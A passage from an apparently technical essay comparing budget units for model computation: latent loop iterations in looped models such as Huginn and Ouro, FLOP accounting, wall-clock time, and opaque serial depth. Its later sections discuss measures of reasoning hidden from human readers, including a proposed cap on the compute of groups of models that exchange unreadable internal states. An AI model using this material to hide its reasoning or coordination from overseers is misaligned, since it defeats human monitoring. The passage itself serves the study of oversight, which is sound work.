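After r iterations, the last two layers predict the next token from the final state. With 32 iterations, the computation runs through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the network stores only eight.

During training, the researchers drew the number of iterations at random, with an average of about 32, so the model works at many settings. A user can fix the number or let the model stop before the maximum (*early exit*) once another iteration barely changes its prediction. With this rule, Huginn used about 3.5 more iterations per token on exam questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

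Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, repeats its entire stack of layers. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion version, and the model normally runs it four times. Ouro also learns when to exit. After loop t, a small component called the exit gate computes a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

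1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model exits at the first loop where this reaches a threshold that the user sets. For example, if the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three loops, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 stops it after three.

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages, because ordinary training tends to make it always use the last loop. They first rewarded it for spreading its exits across the loops. Then they froze the rest of the network and trained the gate to continue only when another loop had measurably reduced the prediction error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four.

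### Feeding the internal state back as input

The second design is *continuous thought*. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in a system called Coconut. An ordinary model's last layer produces a list of numbers, the last hidden state, from which the model chooses a token. That token becomes the next input, which doesn't include the other information in the hidden state. Coconut skips the choice of token and feeds the hidden state itself back as the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to writing text.

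To teach a model to do this, Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced the first reasoning step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. They tested a version of GPT-2 on logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of statements. Accuracy rose as the number of continuous thoughts increased from zero to six, and the model beat a version trained to write out all its reasoning. Their explanation is that one continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas written reasoning commits to one. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced the design on models with up to four billion parameters.

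Each of Coconut's continuous thoughts takes a whole forward pass, so a limit on forward passes counts them, but a limit on generated tokens does not. Neither limit counts Huginn's iterations, because they all happen inside one pass. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that looping adds depth, while continuous thoughts make the sequence longer.

| Model | What one iteration repeats | Layers run in four iterations |
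|---|---|---|
| Huginn | The four middle layers | 16 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | The full stack of 24 layers | 96 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | The full stack of 48 layers | 192 |
| Coconut | A whole forward pass, at a new position | Four times the network's layers |

*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design that loops single layers, which makes the range wider still. These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model like Huginn needs ten iterations to answer the radon question, and a model like the larger Ouro needs three. The second model has the lower threshold in iterations, but it runs 144 layers, while the first runs only 40 in its repeated block.

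### What extra iterations buy

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens and tested it at several iteration counts on benchmarks including ARC-Easy, MMLU and WinoGrande. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two things a sentence refers to. A model that guessed at random would score 25% on ARC-Easy and MMLU and 50% on WinoGrande.

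| Iterations | ARC-Easy | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 24.9% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 29.2% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 31.4% | 59.4% |

Most of the gain on ARC-Easy came in the first eight iterations, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance until somewhere between eight and sixteen. On school maths word problems, where Huginn also wrote out its reasoning, it scored 0% with one iteration and 42% with 32. The number of useful iterations also depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

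The one-iteration scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, because Huginn rarely had to answer after a single iteration during training. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained the same network with only one pass through the middle block. After 180 billion tokens each, the single-pass version scored about 2% on the maths problems and the looped version scored about 10%. But the looped version had done far more arithmetic. Training Huginn took nearly as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

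Extra loops seem to help a model combine facts without helping it store more of them. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on invented biographies and found that both looped and ordinary networks memorised about two bits per parameter. They also trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, without writing intermediate steps. A two-layer network got 7.5% right when it ran once and 78% when it looped six times. An ordinary twelve-layer network, which runs the same number of layers, got 35%. This suggests that in the radon question, more loops could help a model get from 86 to radon.

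More loops can also make a model worse. Ouro's smaller version scored 41% on MMLU with one loop and 67% with four, the most it had used in the later stages of training, but 64% with eight. The 2.6-billion-parameter version, after further training to write out its reasoning, had a much larger drop. Its score on olympiad problems fell from 76% with four loops to 39% with eight. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its score peaked at 70% with three loops and fell to 65% with four.

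Training with more loops did not prevent this in a large experiment on coding models. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four models with seven billion parameters each on 18 trillion tokens, giving them one, two, three and four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, they scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4%, respectively. Their averages across ten benchmarks followed the same pattern, at 38.0%, 46.5%, 36.9% and 34.3%.

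Yang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to how these models save time. The models run the loops for neighbouring tokens in parallel, so a token's second loop starts from the previous token's first-loop state instead of its own. They argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit shrinks after the second. The internal measurements are consistent with this, since later updates often partly reversed earlier ones. But the claim that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit compares a distance between internal states with a change in predictions, and a ratio of such different quantities means little. Because there was only one model per loop count, chance variation in training could also explain some of the drop. The result is better read as a warning about this parallel design than as evidence that two loops are optimal in general.

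You et al. took an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters and further trained copies of it as an ordinary model, a Huginn-style looped model and an Ouro-style one. On AIME problems, the looped versions gained more accuracy from each doubling of computation, but they remained less accurate than the ordinary version for the same amount of computation. In the Ouro-style model, the second iteration improved the prediction for only about a quarter of tokens. It barely changed the prediction for 52.3% of tokens and made it worse for 21.7%.

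Their remedy, TaH2, is an adaptive looped model that uses measured improvements to learn which tokens to give another iteration. The ordinary version averaged 37.7% across ten benchmarks, while TaH2 averaged 40.6% with at most two iterations and 42.5% with at most eight. The Ouro-style model fell from 37.3% with two iterations to 36.4% with four. So extra loops can keep helping if the model uses them selectively.

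Adaptive models complicate the budget because they may typically use far fewer iterations than they are allowed. The TaH2 model with a maximum of eight iterations did only 2.37 times as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary version, so it must have stopped well short of eight on most tokens, typically using a little over two.

Neither figure limits the computation in a whole reply. The two-loop LoopCoder scored 35.4% on a set of competitive programming problems, while a variant trained further to write out its reasoning scored 62.3%, also with two loops per token. An evaluator could add up the iterations over all tokens, but the total wouldn't show how they are distributed. Four hundred iterations could be a hundred tokens with four loops each or four hundred tokens with one. These budgets are very different for the larger reasoning version of Ouro, which scored 3% on the 2024 AIME with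 one loop per token even though it could write out its reasoning.

### How much a repeated block is worth

Two models that repeat blocks of the same size may not benefit equally from each repetition. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured that benefit by comparing repeated blocks with new ones. In their main experiment, they trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 distinct layers. The looped models had two unshared layers at each end and, between them, a block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. At a given width, all the models did nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the looped ones stored fewer parameters.

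The researchers then fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here L is the model's prediction error on text held out from training, and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters that each pass uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of times that block runs. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The exponent φ determines how much the repetitions add. Running one block r times would be as good as having r different blocks if φ were 1, and every run after the first would add nothing if φ were 0.

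The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A block run four times therefore counts as about 1.9 different blocks (4^0.46). In the paper's example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

These figures follow roughly from the parameter counts. About 200 million of the 410 million parameters are in the layers that run once, and the other 210 million are in the repeated block. Counting the block 1.9 times gives 200 + 1.9 × 210, or about 600 million, which is close to the paper's 580 million. Training compute depends on all four runs of the block, which gives 200 + 4 × 210, or about a billion.

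The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. A common shortcut, sending the training signal back through only the later loops, lowered φ to 0.38. Huginn's training used a version of this shortcut. Adding *hyperconnections*, which carry information between loops along parallel paths, raised φ to 0.65. Four repetitions are worth about 1.7 blocks at the lower value and about 2.5 at the higher one. The same number of iterations can therefore be worth different numbers of blocks, even in models with blocks of the same size. Block size also matters. In *LoopFormer* (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026), larger blocks and more loops both improved reasoning.

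φ should not be used to convert one model's iterations into another's. The exponent compares models trained with different numbers of loops, and it doesn't predict the effect of running more loops in a finished model. It also describes average error on text, while budget-relative knowledge concerns particular questions. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between their models on maths word problems or basic reasoning tasks, and they warn that values of φ measured against different baselines are not comparable.

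### The count as a dial within one model

A defender of iteration counts could give up on comparing models and still argue that the count is the natural unit within one looped model. In a model that always runs the same number of loops per token, each iteration runs the same layers. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and a user can increase it one step at a time.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this view in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. They trained small looped models to simulate simple machines that change state as they read a sequence of symbols. Given a machine's rules and up to 32 symbols in the prompt, the model had to work out the machine's final state. It got the state after the first symbol at loop 1, the state after the second at loop 2, and so on. Each loop therefore corresponded to one step of inference, much as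 each step number does in Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's step logic.

An intervention confirmed that the model used these intermediate states. The researchers copied the internal state at the eighth symbol, after loop 8, from one run into another with the same later symbols. In all 237 pairs where the copy should have changed the outcome, the second run followed the first through the remaining 24 steps, and this held in each of ten models. The match between loops and steps is partly due to the training, which gave the models one loop per symbol. Geiping and colleagues' results suggest no such simple correspondence in Huginn.

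The loop count is a less dependable control past the number of loops used in training. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained to give the final answer at loop 32 were always right at that loop, but only 61% right at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. What the training rewarded caused this drop. When the researchers instead trained on the answer at one randomly chosen symbol in each sequence, models kept 99.8% of their final answers at loop 64. *SanSi* (2026) reports a milder decline in a model trained with eight loops, from 72.0% at loop 8 to 70.1% at loop 16. Some answers improved over those extra loops, but more got worse.

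Under the schema's "at most" rule, a model that answers correctly at loop 32 still counts as knowing the answer at a budget of 64. But the evaluator must choose the stopping point without looking at the answers, or the score will be inflated. If a model guessed independently at each of eight loop counts on a four-option question, it would be right at least once about 90% of the time. Real models' answers change much less from loop to loop, so their scores would be inflated less. Setting the stopping rule in advance, or testing it on reworded questions, guards against this inflation.

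An answer can also be readable in a model's state before the model can use it. Zhou and colleagues froze each symbol's internal state at the loop where its answer first became readable, then let the rest of the computation continue. Final accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%, even in models that normally kept their answers well. Freezing the states four loops later did not reduce accuracy. By analogy, a probe might find "86" in a looped model's state several iterations before the model could use it to get to radon. The threshold for the first fact would then depend on whether knowing it means that a probe can find it or that the model can reason from it.

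Fixing the number of loops does not fully specify the computation. As Ouro generates text, each loop stores information about each token for later tokens to use. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one loop's record to save memory. Running four loops per token each time, the smaller model still scored 79% on school maths problems with only the last loop's record, but 19% with only the first's. An evaluator who states a budget in iterations should therefore also report which stored states the model could read.

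### Models that do not loop

For an ordinary model, the count is either undefined or always one. If the evaluator counts each pass through the layers as one iteration and allows one per token, the model can answer the radon question immediately or write four thousand tokens of reasoning first, and stay within the limit either way. If the evaluator instead adds up the iterations over the whole reply, the count is just the number of forward passes.

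Diffusion models are harder to classify. Geiping and colleagues note that Huginn's repeated updates resemble those of a diffusion model. But a diffusion model that revises text may produce a readable draft in every round, so its rounds would not be latent iterations by the usual definition, although they serve much the same purpose.

Outsiders would also struggle to check an iteration limit, because neither the text nor a bill that lists tokens shows how many iterations the model ran for each token. If the model can exit early, even someone who knows the maximum needs the model's internal records to find out how many iterations it used on a particular question.

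## Floating-point operations and wall-clock time

A limit on floating-point operations (FLOP) applies to ordinary, looped and diffusion models, because every network does arithmetic. It also covers the work a network does between one token and the next. A count of latent iterations is not very informative for a model that doesn't loop.

### Estimating the arithmetic

Most of a network's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by its *parameters*, the values it learned in training. The network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token. N usually excludes the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers.

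*Attention*, the mechanism that combines information across positions, adds work that grows with the length of the text. Suppose a token has s others before it, and the model represents each token by d numbers (its *width*). A layer needs about 2sd operations to score the earlier positions for relevance and another 2sd to add up what they contribute. Early tokens have few others before them, so the average over a text of s tokens is half of this total, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, also derives. For a model with L layers, this gives the formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use:

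FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2Lsd

In the standard design, N is about 12Ld², so the attention term is s/(12d) times the parameter term. A model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 120 billion parameters and needs 240 billion FLOP per token before attention. Attention adds less than 1% in a 1,000-token text, doubles the total at 120,000 tokens, and takes about eight times as many FLOP as the parameters at a million. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that processing a million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model took 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, of which the parameters accounted for 8.1 × 10¹⁷.

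A *mixture-of-experts* model divides parts of its layers into many small blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the *active* parameters, the ones used for a given token. The company DeepSeek describes two such models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so it needs about 98 billion FLOP per token. Counting all its parameters would give 3.2 trillion. Its attention needs a separate formula because the model compresses earlier text and uses only part of it. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as the company's previous model, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

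In a looped model, the parameters in the repeated block count once per iteration. With N_once parameters outside the block, N_rec inside it and r iterations, the estimate before attention is

FLOP per token ≈ 2(N_once + rN_rec)

Huginn, the looped model, has about 1.5 billion parameters in its four repeated layers and another 1.5 billion in the layers that run once. A forward pass with one iteration takes 6 billion FLOP per token, and one with 32 iterations takes 2 × (1.5 + 48), or 99 billion. This agrees with Geiping and colleagues, who compare the model's full test-time computation to that of an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

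The same reasoning applies to diffusion models. A model that revises 200 tokens over 50 rounds processes 10,000 token positions, at about 2N FLOP each, unless it saves results between rounds.

### Accounting choices

Even if evaluators agree on the number of operations per token, the total for a run depends on what they count. One example is a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply. Attention adds few operations at this length and can be ignored.

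| What the evaluator counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The reply only | 2.0 × 10¹³ |
| The prompt and the reply | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| The prompt and reply, including rejected speculative drafts | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| The prompt and ten replies, nine of them discarded | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| The prompt and reply, with no stored results | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |

The last figure is so large because a model without stored results has to process the whole text again for each new token, about 105,000 positions in total instead of 1,100. In practice, models store the results that later tokens need, so *Scale or Reason?* (2025) calculates the compute for a reply as one pass over the prompt plus a series of single-token passes.

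Reusing stored results can also avoid most of the computation needed to process a prompt. DeepSeek keeps these results on disk, so a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one can skip processing the shared text. The second user gets the same answer with about a tenth of the arithmetic. What a model knows shouldn't depend on whether someone else asked first, so the budget should count the processing of the whole prompt once in every run, even if stored results were used.

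Discarded replies should count toward the budget if the method depends on them. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the compute for the prompt once and adds the compute for every completion, which matches the rule that the budget for a run of ten attempts includes all ten.

Rejected drafts are harder to classify. In the table, a model with one billion parameters drafts four tokens per round, and the reply grows by three tokens per round on average. The large model computes at five positions to gain three tokens, so it does about two-thirds more arithmetic on the reply than it would without drafts. An evaluator measuring how much computation a run used should include this extra arithmetic, but for a claim about the model itself it is better to leave the drafts out, since they affect only speed.

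Authors also differ in what they count as one operation. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) points out that many treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which halves the total. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses six FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, although six is the usual figure for training, where a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. Two evaluators could therefore report totals for the same run that differ by a factor of six. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that some published formulas double the attention term by including attention from each token to later ones, which the network ignores.

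There is no standard way to convert between operations at different numerical precisions. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 32 bits, 8 bits or 4 bits, and multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry. DeepSeek converts its totals into 8-bit operations. It also notes that multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster on existing chips than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but could be a third more efficient on future ones. A conversion based on speed would therefore change with the hardware. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to cap the size of a computation, treating one 32-bit operation as worth about thirty 4-bit ones. Until there is a standard, an evaluator should report the precision along with the total.

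### The case for FLOP

Counting floating-point operations captures computation that the other units miss. Filler takes about 2N operations per position whether the user or the model writes it, and a second copy of the prompt takes at least as many as the first. Each extra loop adds to the total. Operation counts from different networks can also be added, so one budget can cover a model, its smaller draft model and a probe that reads its internal state.

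*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) lists as another advantage that one can calculate FLOP without knowing the hardware. The review also warns that the term has no formal, universal definition, but an evaluator can address this by publishing the formula along with the limit. Missing information about the model is a harder problem, because an outsider can't calculate the total without the number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret.

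FLOP also roughly tracks what a run costs its owner, since chips and electricity are used mostly for arithmetic. But it omits the time and energy used to move data between memory and processor or between chips. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) points out that mixture-of-experts models can greatly reduce arithmetic without a proportional gain in speed. It also compares a looped model with a mixture-of-experts model and finds that the looped model did better relative to its number of parameters but worse relative to its FLOP.

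### Order and size

A FLOP total doesn't show whether the operations ran in sequence or in parallel, as Dehghani and colleagues and *The Framework Tax* (2023) both note. Processing a thousand dots in the prompt takes about as much arithmetic as writing a thousand tokens of reasoning. A FLOP limit alone wouldn't distinguish the two runs, even though the model can build on its earlier results only when it writes out its reasoning.

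Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different shapes and found that, for a given number of parameters, depth hardly affected average prediction error. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and the two do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token. This seems to support ignoring the order of the operations. But the error is averaged over web text, where few tokens depend on a long chain of steps, as the answers to questions like the radon one do.

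The other objection to FLOP is that the same budget gives a smaller model more tokens. With 10¹⁴ FLOP, a model with one billion active parameters can process 50,000 tokens, while a model with 100 billion can process only 500, and neither allowance is clearly more generous. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and its V4-Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash can process almost four times as many tokens for the same FLOP. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash achieves comparable results to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it gets a larger thinking budget, but does worse on tests of knowledge. Extra tokens can make up for size when a problem needs more steps, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned.

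Huginn shows the same limit from another direction. With 32 iterations, it does about seven times as much arithmetic per token as OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues tested both on science questions from a set called OpenBookQA. Huginn scored 38.2% and OLMo-7B scored 42.2% from memory, but when the prompt included a relevant fact, they scored 49.2% and 49.8%. The researchers conclude that Huginn is capable but has memorised fewer facts. (It also trained on about a third as many tokens, which probably explains part of the gap.)

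The size objection is weaker if equal budgets only have to mean equal amounts of computation. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results in any unit. An evaluator still has to decide whether to give a larger model the same amount of arithmetic as a smaller one or proportionally more.

### Absolute and relative limits

An *absolute* limit gives every model the same number of operations. A *relative* limit is a multiple of the number of operations the model itself uses in a forward pass for one token. The table compares an absolute limit of 10¹³ FLOP with a relative limit of 100 forward passes, again ignoring attention.

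| Active parameters | Tokens allowed by 10¹³ FLOP | FLOP allowed by 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 billion | 50 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 10 trillion | 0 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Under the absolute limit, the largest model can't finish a single token, so by the schema for budget-relative knowledge it would know nothing at that budget, not even the sum of two and two. This result is right if the question is what someone can get from a fixed amount of arithmetic, but strange if the question is what information the model contains.

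A relative limit always leaves room for an answer, provided it covers the prompt. In an ordinary model, it is almost the same as a limit on the number of positions at which the network computes, so supplied filler counts toward it as well as written reasoning. But the limit grows with the model. Doubling the number of active parameters also doubles the arithmetic that the model may use. If the larger model answers more questions within 100 passes, some of the improvement may come from the extra arithmetic in each pass. An absolute limit would halve the number of tokens available to the larger model, and its score could fall even if it had learned more.

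The compute used by a looped model's forward pass depends on how many iterations it runs. For example, a hundred Huginn passes take 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP with one iteration each and 9.9 × 10¹² FLOP with 32. A relative limit is therefore meaningless for a looped model unless the evaluator fixes the number of iterations in a standard pass.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a relative rule of this kind, which would cap the FLOP used on any one token, apart from processing the prompt, at a fixed multiple of the model's average per token. They want to rule out a model that does a huge computation in one pass, stores the results, and then uses them to write thousands of tokens with almost no further computation. The cap still lets some tokens take more computation than others, though Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that uses such as real-time robot control might need larger variations. The rule detects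 uneven computation across tokens but not overall growth, because the cap rises with the average. If a model within the cap began using ten times as many FLOP on every token, it would still be within the cap.

### Maximum FLOP of an opaque system

Sheffield and colleagues, working at Redwood Research, also propose a measure that counts only arithmetic whose intermediate results people can't read. They define an *opaque system* as one or more AI models that interact without passing their information through human-readable tokens. Roughly, a token counts as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human material such as text and still treats it as that kind of data. Their measure, the *maximum FLOP of an opaque system*, is the amount of arithmetic in the largest such system within a deployment.

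A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, excluding attention, to fill a context of a million tokens. All of that computation can belong to one opaque system even if the model reasons in plain English, because its last prediction can draw directly on the internal states at every earlier position. A model that passed its internal state from each position to the next, without writing anything, would have about the same FLOP count.

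Suppose a thousand such models work together for the same length of time. If they communicate only in readable text, each message separates one system from another, and the maximum stays at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If they send each other internal states, they form a single opaque system that uses 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The deployment does about the same arithmetic in both cases, so an ordinary FLOP total wouldn't distinguish them. The length of the longest unreadable chain would also change little, because the thousand models work in parallel.

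Sheffield and colleagues propose the measure because they worry more about a group of models that share internal states than about a single model that reasons in them. They add that once such models exist, connecting them may be very easy.

The measure is too coarse for most other comparisons. It gives nearly the same score to an ordinary model that has read a long document and to a model that has spent a million steps reasoning out of sight, although the second could follow a far longer hidden argument. It also rises in proportion to the arithmetic each model does, so it would grow steadily as developers build larger ordinary models. Sheffield and colleagues therefore intend it for very large jumps. As a budget variable, it would restrict only the work that readers can't follow, so a group of models could still exchange any number of readable messages.

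### Wall-clock time

*Wall-clock time* is the number of seconds between a question and its answer. Anyone can measure it with a stopwatch for any system, including those whose developers publish nothing. But it depends as much on the hardware as on the model.

Suppose a model needs 300 tokens to reason its way to an answer, and the limit is five seconds.

| Conditions | Time per pass | Passes | Total time |
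|---|---|---|---|
| One request alone on the server | 20 ms | 300 | 6.0 s |
| The same server, handling many requests | 60 ms | 300 | 18.0 s |
| One request, on chips twice as fast | 10 ms | 300 | 3.0 s |
| One request, with speculative decoding | 24 ms | 100 | 2.4 s |

The model writes the same 300 tokens every time, but with a five-second limit it would count as knowing the answer under the last two conditions and not the first two. Wall-clock time is therefore very far from implementation-invariant.

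The figures in the table are invented, but real differences are just as large. The million-token run with the 405-billion-parameter model took 77 seconds on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips had a reduced power supply and could do at most 800 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the full-power version. If speed rose in proportion, the full-power chips would need about 62 seconds, so the same model would meet a 70-second limit on the full-power chips and miss it on the others. Software can matter even more. DeepSeek reports that a new program for running the expert layers made general workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as they were with software that was already strong. At either speed, the six-second answer in the table would meet the limit.

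*Batching*, or processing several requests together, has an even larger effect. Much of the time in a pass goes to fetching data from memory, and a chip can use the parameters it has fetched for many tokens at once. This is also why checking four drafted tokens takes little longer than generating one. Batching raises the server's total output but usually slows down each user. In measurements from *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025), total output rose about 20-fold as simultaneous requests increased from 2 to 768. Because 384 times as many requests shared that output, each ran about 19 times more slowly.

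Batching can also change the answer. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits and occasionally change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. DeepSeek wrote its software so that each token comes out the same wherever it falls in a batch. An evaluator who compares times on other systems should check that the answers stay the same.

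The amount of arithmetic can also increase with little change in running time. In the standard looped design, each loop starts only after the previous one finishes, so two loops take about twice as long as one. LoopCoder avoids most of this delay by running its loops in parallel, and Yang and colleagues report a latency close to that of a single pass. The two-loop version does roughly twice the arithmetic of the one-loop version in nearly the same time, so the second loop counts toward a FLOP limit but hardly toward a time limit.

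### When seconds are the right limit

In some cases, the budget variable should depend on hardware. If a robot has half a second to avoid a collision, an answer that arrives after two seconds is useless, however little arithmetic it took. Dehghani and colleagues note that the delay before a response is an important measure for real-time systems. For these uses, time is the only candidate variable that matches the real constraint, and faster chips make the system better at its task.

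A claim about wall-clock time is about a whole system, so it must describe that system. The evaluator should report the type and number of chips, their power limits and memory speeds, the numerical precision, the software version, the number of simultaneous requests and any speculative decoding. The evaluator should also say whether the server had already stored the prompt and whether the measured time includes network delays and queueing. Because load varies, the claim also needs a success rate, not just an average time. Such a claim might read: "On eight H200 chips, at full precision, with this software, at most 16 simultaneous requests and no stored prompt, the system answers within two seconds of receiving the question in 99% of attempts."

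The evaluator also has to measure the right kind of speed. Dehghani and colleagues distinguish *latency*, the wait for a result, from *throughput*, the number of results per second. A server that finishes a batch of 100 requests in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but each user waits the full second. A robot that must react within half a second couldn't rely on that server, even though the server averages a hundredth of a second per request.

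Running operations in parallel can shorten wall-clock time only so far, because some operations need the results of others. With unlimited processors and no delay in moving data, the time for a run would depend on the speed of one operation and the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. Adding chips doesn't shorten that chain, because its length is a property of the computation.

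## Serial depth between readable outputs

The budget variable could be the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, since every architecture has such a chain. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain that passes through no output a person can read.

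Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a quantity from complexity theory that is defined without reference to layers. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. An attention layer runs more steps in sequence than a single multiplication does, and engineers can disagree about whether the rescaling between two layers is also a layer.

### Circuit depth

A *circuit* breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, and passes the output of each gate to the gates that use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two types of gate. One combines two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, since gates on separate paths can run simultaneously.

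To add eight numbers, a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. This takes seven additions but has a depth of three. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Most of a neural network's computation consists of such sums, so logarithms appear in every formula below.

Many circuits compute the same function, and some are needlessly deep. The *circuit depth* of a function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, among circuits C of a permitted size:

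Depth(f) = min over C of (length of the longest path in C)

By definition, therefore, two programs that compute the same function have the same depth, however their steps are arranged.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

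| Part of the network | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The depth of 9 is only an upper bound, because a shallower circuit may exist. This network's true depth is 1, because once the weights are fixed, its output is a piecewise linear function of a single number, and the rules allow any such function as one gate. This shortcut isn't available for networks with thousands of inputs, and finding their shallowest circuit is probably intractable. In practice, researchers construct a circuit and report its depth as an upper bound.

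### Why the circuit needs a size limit

Without a limit on size, a lookup table would make every function shallow. A table for n binary inputs has 2ⁿ entries, and a circuit can find the right one in about n steps. With 300 inputs, the table would have about 10⁹⁰ entries but a depth of only about 300. A network that reasoned for a million steps on those inputs would then get a depth score of about 300 at most.

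Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring the number of gates to be polynomial in the network's parameter count. This has the same difficulty Aaronson described with chess, since a polynomial limit doesn't give a specific number for any single network. Sheffield and colleagues, whose version of the measure Redwood Research first published in September 2026, raise the same objection and set a deliberately loose limit of 10²⁶ gates. The exact limit should rarely matter, because complexity theorists doubt that moderately larger circuits can generally be much shallower.

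### Outputs that break the chain

When a model writes "86" before answering "radon", a person can read the intermediate result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark such outputs as interpretable, along with the prompt and the final answer, and a path ends when it reaches a marked output. The chain from Tesla to 86 and the chain from 86 to radon are then counted separately, and the opaque serial depth is the length of the longer one.

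The result depends heavily on which outputs the evaluator marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide. The evaluator can test whether readers of an output can answer questions about the model's reasoning, for example by changing some prompts in a known way and checking whether readers can tell from the reasoning alone which prompts were changed. The evaluator can also look at training. An output is probably readable if training pushed the model to imitate human text or please human readers, and pushed it only weakly towards anything else.

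A reader can understand an output without being able to follow the reasoning that produced it. If a diffusion model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Serial depth is still counted afresh from each draft, because both are readable.

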